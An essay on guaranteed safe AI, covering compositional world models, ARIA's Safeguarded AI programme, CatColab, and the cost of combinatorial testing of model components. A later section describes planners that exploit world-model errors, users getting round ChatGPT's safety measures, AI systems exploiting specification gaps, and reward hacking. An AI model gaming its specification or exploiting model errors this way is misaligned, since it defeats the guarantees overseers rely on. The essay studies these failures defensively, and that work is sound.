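Proofs about models are the basis of guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the approach into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which of the system's effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or other checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

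For an AI system that controls a power grid, the specification might require the chance of a blackout in any year to be below 1 in 10,000. The world model would predict how the grid responds to each command, and the verifier would calculate an upper bound on that chance. The bound applies to the modelled grid, so if the model leaves out something that matters, the real grid can fail even when the proof is correct.

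Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate, which means allowing for more outcomes than can occur. If a power line carries between 95 and 105 megawatts, a model that allows 90 to 110 is safe to use, because a proof for the wider range also covers the narrower one. Over-approximation helps with errors in the variables a model contains, but not with variables it omits.

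They propose composition as a way to save computation. The most ambitious models would be formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics, which would take enormous resources to produce and check. They suggest joining approximate models as modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also expect a single system to use rigorous models of its sensors and much looser models of people, so a composite may join components of very different reliability.

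The verifier can find some high-degree faults without anyone testing groups of components. For example, if a world model includes the power supply described earlier and its 14-unit limit, a verifier that examines the whole composite will find that five components overload it. Small-group checks are more useful for testing whether the joined model matches the world and whether its components use shared variables consistently. They also help when a composite is too large for the verifier.

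### Component libraries in 2025 and 2026

davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, proposed building tools for understanding systems at a global scale with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. (Dalrymple also goes by davidad.) He then directed a programme on the subject at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million.

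In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency has since dropped a planned strand of machine-learning research and put more effort into the tools, because general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by an outside observer, lists three remaining parts of the theory work: software for programming with category theory, a general framework for building systems out of smaller parts, and example applications.

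Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes what should exist when the programme ends in late 2027, including languages for world models, operators for joining models, and "a library of composability results". The library appears to be a collection of mathematical results about when joined models keep their properties, rather than a stock of ready-made components. The infrastructure should also let teams of people and AI agents edit copies of a model and merge them, and when a merge fails, it should identify the constraint that the new version violates.

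One of the programme's teams has made some progress towards a stock of components. According to ARIA, the team built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, and is working with industrial partners to deliver more drugs on time.

The clearest public examples of reusable components come from CatColab, ARIA-supported modelling software from the Topos Institute. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes a small model in which more prey leads to more predators, and more predators lead to less prey. A user can import this model twice, once for rabbits and grass and once for foxes and rabbits, and set the predator in the first copy and the prey in the second to the same variable, Rabbit.

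Later releases extended this to more kinds of model. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) starts with a standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and adds vaccination. In *CatColab v0.6* (2026), released in June, users can join models by sharing variables in every modelling language the software supports. They can also search for existing models to reuse and see a diagram of how a composite model was assembled.

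None of the three posts mentions a fault that came from joining models. The one serious bug they describe damaged saved documents so that users could not open them. The lack of reported composition faults is very weak evidence that joining models is safe, because the posts are release announcements rather than bug records, and their examples have only a few parts. There is not yet a collection of world-model composition bugs like those for Linux or Drupal.

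Reuse also seems to be at an early stage outside the programme. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (Da Costa, Namjoshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a field in which researchers develop custom designs that rarely build on one another. It proposes a standard set of blocks for discrete processes, such as logic, and continuous ones, such as physical motion.

Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, an essay from the CatColab project, argues that competent programmers cause bugs mainly by misunderstanding the assumptions behind abstractions or how the abstractions interact. It offers no data for this, but it gives a good example of a check that takes little effort. The example uses a US airline dataset with three tables: tickets, the one-way journeys on each ticket, and the individual flights in each journey. Each flight has links to its journey and its ticket, and each journey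 has a link to its ticket.

Suppose a flight links to ticket A and to a journey that belongs to ticket B. Every link leads to an existing record, so checking each link separately finds no error. A program can find the error only by following both routes from the flight and comparing the tickets. The essay's remedy is to state a rule that both routes must lead to the same ticket, which software then checks for every row.

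### What counts as a factor in a world model

A world model has several kinds of factor besides the presence or absence of a component. The model of foxes, rabbits and grass can illustrate them, with invented faults:

| Factor | A fault it could help to cause |
|---|---|
| Choice of component | The grass model assumes growth all year, but the rabbit model assumes a winter |
| Version | A new grass model gives dry weight, but the rabbit model expects fresh weight |
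| Parameter range | Ecologists tested the fox model with up to 5 rabbits per hectare, but the rabbit model produces 20 |
| Shared variable | "Rabbits" includes the young in one model but not in the other |
| Time step | The composite updates once a month, which is too slow for one of its models |

The time step can make a component fail even if it works alone. Suppose a component closes the gap between a room's temperature and its target at a rate of 3 per hour. With steps of 0.1 hours, each step removes 30% of the gap, and the temperature settles. If someone joins the component to a slow weather model and runs both in one-hour steps, each step removes 300% of the gap. A gap of 1 degree becomes −2, then 4, then −8, so the predicted temperature moves further from the target with every step.

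The way users tie variables together is also a factor with many possible values. Two copies of the predator–prey model have four variables, and each could stand for foxes, rabbits or grass, which gives 3^4 = 81 possible assignments. If foxes, rabbits and grass all have the same type, a type check will accept all 81 assignments, including those in which grass eats foxes.

Counting only components can therefore greatly underestimate how many checks are needed. Fifty components form 19,600 triples. If each component has three versions in use, each triple has 27 version combinations, which brings the total to 529,200 checks. At one minute each, that is about a year of computing. Library maintainers could avoid most of these checks by withdrawing old versions, which is probably easier than testing them all.

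### One composite or a whole library

Engineers who have already chosen a composite have much less to check than those who want to approve every composite a library allows. If fifty components are all permanently present, the engineers do not need to test different combinations of them. They can run the actual composite and vary its parameters, time step and starting conditions. They would check small groups mainly to locate a problem or to compare part of the model with measurements.

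A library of fifty optional components allows 2^50 composites, or about 10^15. Testing each for one minute would take about two billion years. Checking small groups is appealing because any given pair of components occurs in a quarter of these composites. One check of the pair is relevant to all the composites that contain it, although their other components can change the result.

The diagram of a fixed composite can also be used to choose which pairs to check first. If each of the fifty components shares variables with four others, only 100 of the 1,225 pairs are directly connected. Checking those pairs is a sensible start, but it would miss the connections the modellers forgot. For example, a flood model and a power-grid model might share no variables even though a real flood would put a substation under water. Someone who knows the site is more likely to notice the missing connection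 than a program that reads the diagram.

The distinction between one composite and a library matters more if AI agents assemble the models. An agent that can choose among 10^15 composites may choose one that no engineer has considered. Approving the library then means accepting any composite the agent builds from it, unless someone also checks the finished composite.

### The cost for fifty components

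The table compares two ways of testing fifty components that can each be on or off. The first runs every group of up to a certain size in isolation. The second uses a covering array of full composites.

| Largest group covered | Isolated groups | Time at one minute each | Full composites in a covering array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 20 hours | 9 |
| 3 | 20,825 | 14 days | at most 90 |
| 4 | 251,125 | 174 days | at most 235 |
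| 5 | 2,369,885 | 4.5 years | at most 568 |
| 6 | 18,260,585 | 35 years | at most 1,317 |

The figure of nine composites for pairs comes from the exact formula that Sarkar and Colbourn quote. The other numbers in that column are upper bounds from their argument about random tests.

The checks are independent and can run in parallel, so a thousand machines would finish all 18 million in under 13 days, compared with 35 years on one machine. For fully automatic checks, the choice between triples and groups of six therefore depends partly on budget.

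Checking takes much longer if each check requires a real-world measurement. At one day per measurement, the 1,225 pairs would take over three years and the 19,600 triples another 54. Engineers would have to choose which groups to measure, and would probably start with components that have large effects on the outcome they care about.

A full composite takes longer to run than a pair, but covering arrays need so many fewer tests that they can still take less time overall. If each full test took an hour, the array for groups of six would take 55 days on one machine, compared with 35 years for testing the groups in isolation at one minute each. The array for triples would take less than four days.

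When a test fails, the cause is harder to find with a covering array than with a check of a small group. A composite with 25 components switched on contains 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, and any of them could be responsible. If a two-component check fails, the cause is almost certainly in those two components or the connection between them. One common fault can also make many full composites fail and hide other faults, as JHipster's build errors may have done. Some arrays may be impossible to run because many components are alternatives to one another, such as two models of the same river.

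It is therefore reasonable to check pairs in isolation first, fix what fails, and then run a covering array of full composites. For fifty components, checking the 1,225 pairs and the 90 composites that cover the triples would take about five days on one machine, under the same assumptions about time. That is less than half the time it would take to check every triple in isolation, and it also tests the components within full composites.

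### The faults that remain after checking triples

Suppose a composite has ten faults on average before checking, and 5% of them have a degree above three. That percentage is roughly the share among the configuration bugs that Abal and colleagues collected, although they warned against generalising from it. If engineers check every triple perfectly and fix all the faults they find, the expected number left is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

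The chance that at least one fault remains depends on how faults are distributed. If they arise independently and each is unlikely, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is e^−0.5, or 61%. The chance of at least one is therefore

$$1 - e^{-0.5} \approx 39\% .$$

Both inputs are guesses, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

| Expected faults before checking | 1% above degree three | 5% | 10% |
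|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If engineers have already tested each component alone, so that the ten expected faults are all interaction faults, a high-degree share of 9% fits Abal and colleagues' collection better. The chance that any high-degree faults remain then rises to 59%. The chance falls if faults come in clusters. If one misunderstanding typically produces five high-degree faults together, 0.5 expected faults means 0.1 expected misunderstandings, and the chance that any remain is about 10%.

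Perfect checking is the least realistic of these assumptions. If the checks miss just one in twenty of the faults with degree three or less, an average of 0.475 such faults remain, almost as many as the 0.5 of higher degree. The total is then 0.975, and the chance of at least one fault is 62%. If the checks miss one in five, that chance rises to 91%. Engineers whose checks are this unreliable would gain more from better ways of recognising wrong answers than from checking groups of four.

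Testing full composites can also catch faults that checks of isolated triples miss. If each remaining fault needs five particular on/off settings, 90 random composites have a 94% chance of triggering any given one. The expected number of faults left would fall from 0.5 to about 0.03, provided someone notices the failures. The same 90 tests have only an 8% chance of triggering a fault that needs ten particular settings.

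All these figures estimate the chance that a fault exists, which is higher than the chance that it causes harm. A fault in the predicted height of the grass may never affect a decision. A fault that needs several unusual conditions at once may also stay hidden for years in ordinary use, but that is much less reassuring when an AI system uses the model to plan.

### A planner that searches for high scores

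A planner uses a world model to predict the results of many possible plans, scores each prediction, and chooses the plan with the best score. It is therefore likely to choose a bad plan if the model makes it look excellent, and to pass over a good plan if the model makes it look bad. So even if the model's errors are equally often too optimistic and too pessimistic, its errors about the chosen plan will tend to be optimistic.

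The effect can be very large. Suppose the model is badly wrong about one plan in a million, and that each of these plans appears better than any plan the model gets right. A person who picks a plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a faulty one. A planner that scores N random plans will choose a faulty one if it comes across any, and the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N .$$

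This is about 1% for 10,000 plans, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. A planner that moves step by step towards higher scores may need far fewer attempts.

The car example shows how this could happen. The composite predicts a stopping distance of 55 metres in the rain with worn tyres, but the real car needs 70. Suppose the manager of a delivery fleet has always replaced worn tyres before the rainy season. The fleet's records then contain hardly any trips with both conditions, so the model looks very accurate. A planner set to cut costs while keeping stopping distances under 60 metres may then choose worn tyres for every wet day, because they are cheap and the predicted distance is within the limit. A verifier that uses the same model will approve the plan.

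In this case, measuring the pair would have revealed the error. If engineers have measured all the pairs and triples, the remaining errors involve four or more conditions and may be extremely rare in ordinary use. A planner can still find them if they make a plan look good, so their past frequency doesn't limit how often they will matter.

A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues depends on this point. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this lower bound is 90%. But ε has to bound the model's error rate on the steps the planner takes. If engineers estimated ε from the decisions of human operators, and the model is wrong ten times as often on the planner's choices, the bound falls to 37%.

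The paper similarly argues that people or other AI systems may deliberately search for inputs that cause failures, and may be better at finding them than the testers. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. The paper also cites several studies in which AI systems exploited a gap between their designers' specifications and intentions.

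In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple says that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to "reward hack", or exploit for a high score without doing the task properly, because a proof must cover all cases, not only the tested ones. This is a strong argument when the task is to write correct software, but a proof checker doesn't protect against a wrong world model.

Limiting what the planner tries to maximise can help more. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reason to keep searching for a higher score. This works less well when the specification is harder to meet. Suppose one plan in a million passes only because of a model error. If one plan in 100 passes for good reasons, a planner that picks a passing plan at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a faulty one. If only one in a million passes for good reasons,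 the chance is 50%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They argue that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model might be inside the AI system, in a form nobody can inspect. A composite built from a library of auditable components might not be as accurate.

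Before deploying a planner, engineers can run it on the world model, collect the plans with the highest scores, and work out which components and conditions those plans depend on. When testing resources are limited, measuring those groups first is more useful than working through all the triples in order, because errors in those groups would affect the plans the planner scores highest.

### What small-group checks are good for

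Small-group checks find many faults early, when they are easiest to fix. The developer of a new component can run it with each existing component before anyone builds a large composite. Adding one component to a library of fifty creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples, and checking them all takes about 21 hours at one minute each. The results remain useful for every later composite that contains the same versions. The checks also fit Ammann's plan for versioned models, since a program could rerun the affected groups whenever someone merges a change.

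Another advantage is that engineers can measure how much they have checked. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* credits a 2013 paper by Kuhn and colleagues with introducing measures of combinatorial coverage, which work for data sets as well as for tests. It says these measures have applications in software verification, autonomous systems and machine learning. Qin and colleagues report that researchers have recently begun to use combinatorial testing to assess machine-learning models, including large language models.

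The measure suits these systems because it needs only the data and a list of factors. Consider a log of test drives with four factors: weather (dry, rain or snow), light (day or night), tyres (good or worn) and load (empty or full). These factors give 30 possible pairs of values and 44 triples. Suppose the log has every combination for dry and rainy weather, but has snow only by day, with good tyres and an empty car. It covers 27 of the 30 pairs (90%) and 35 of the 44 triples (80%).

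The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentages because engineers can use it to decide which tests to run next. It shows that nobody has tested the car in snow at night, with worn tyres or with a full load, even if the log contains a million kilometres of driving. Another million kilometres in dry weather would add no new combinations.

They can also use it to restrict a planner. If the planner may choose only plans whose triples of conditions all appear in the log, it can't exploit a model error in snow at night. This restriction makes the system less useful in snow, and it still allows an untested combination of four conditions if all its triples have appeared separately. The oracle problem also remains, because someone has to compare each prediction with what happened.

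If the engineers forgot to list the road surface as a factor, the log could cover 100% of the triples and contain no gravel roads. As a partial remedy for such omissions, Ammann's plans include a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs and reports anomalies. The monitor can detect an omitted interaction only after it has begun to affect the system, so it helps only if a backup controller still has time to take over.
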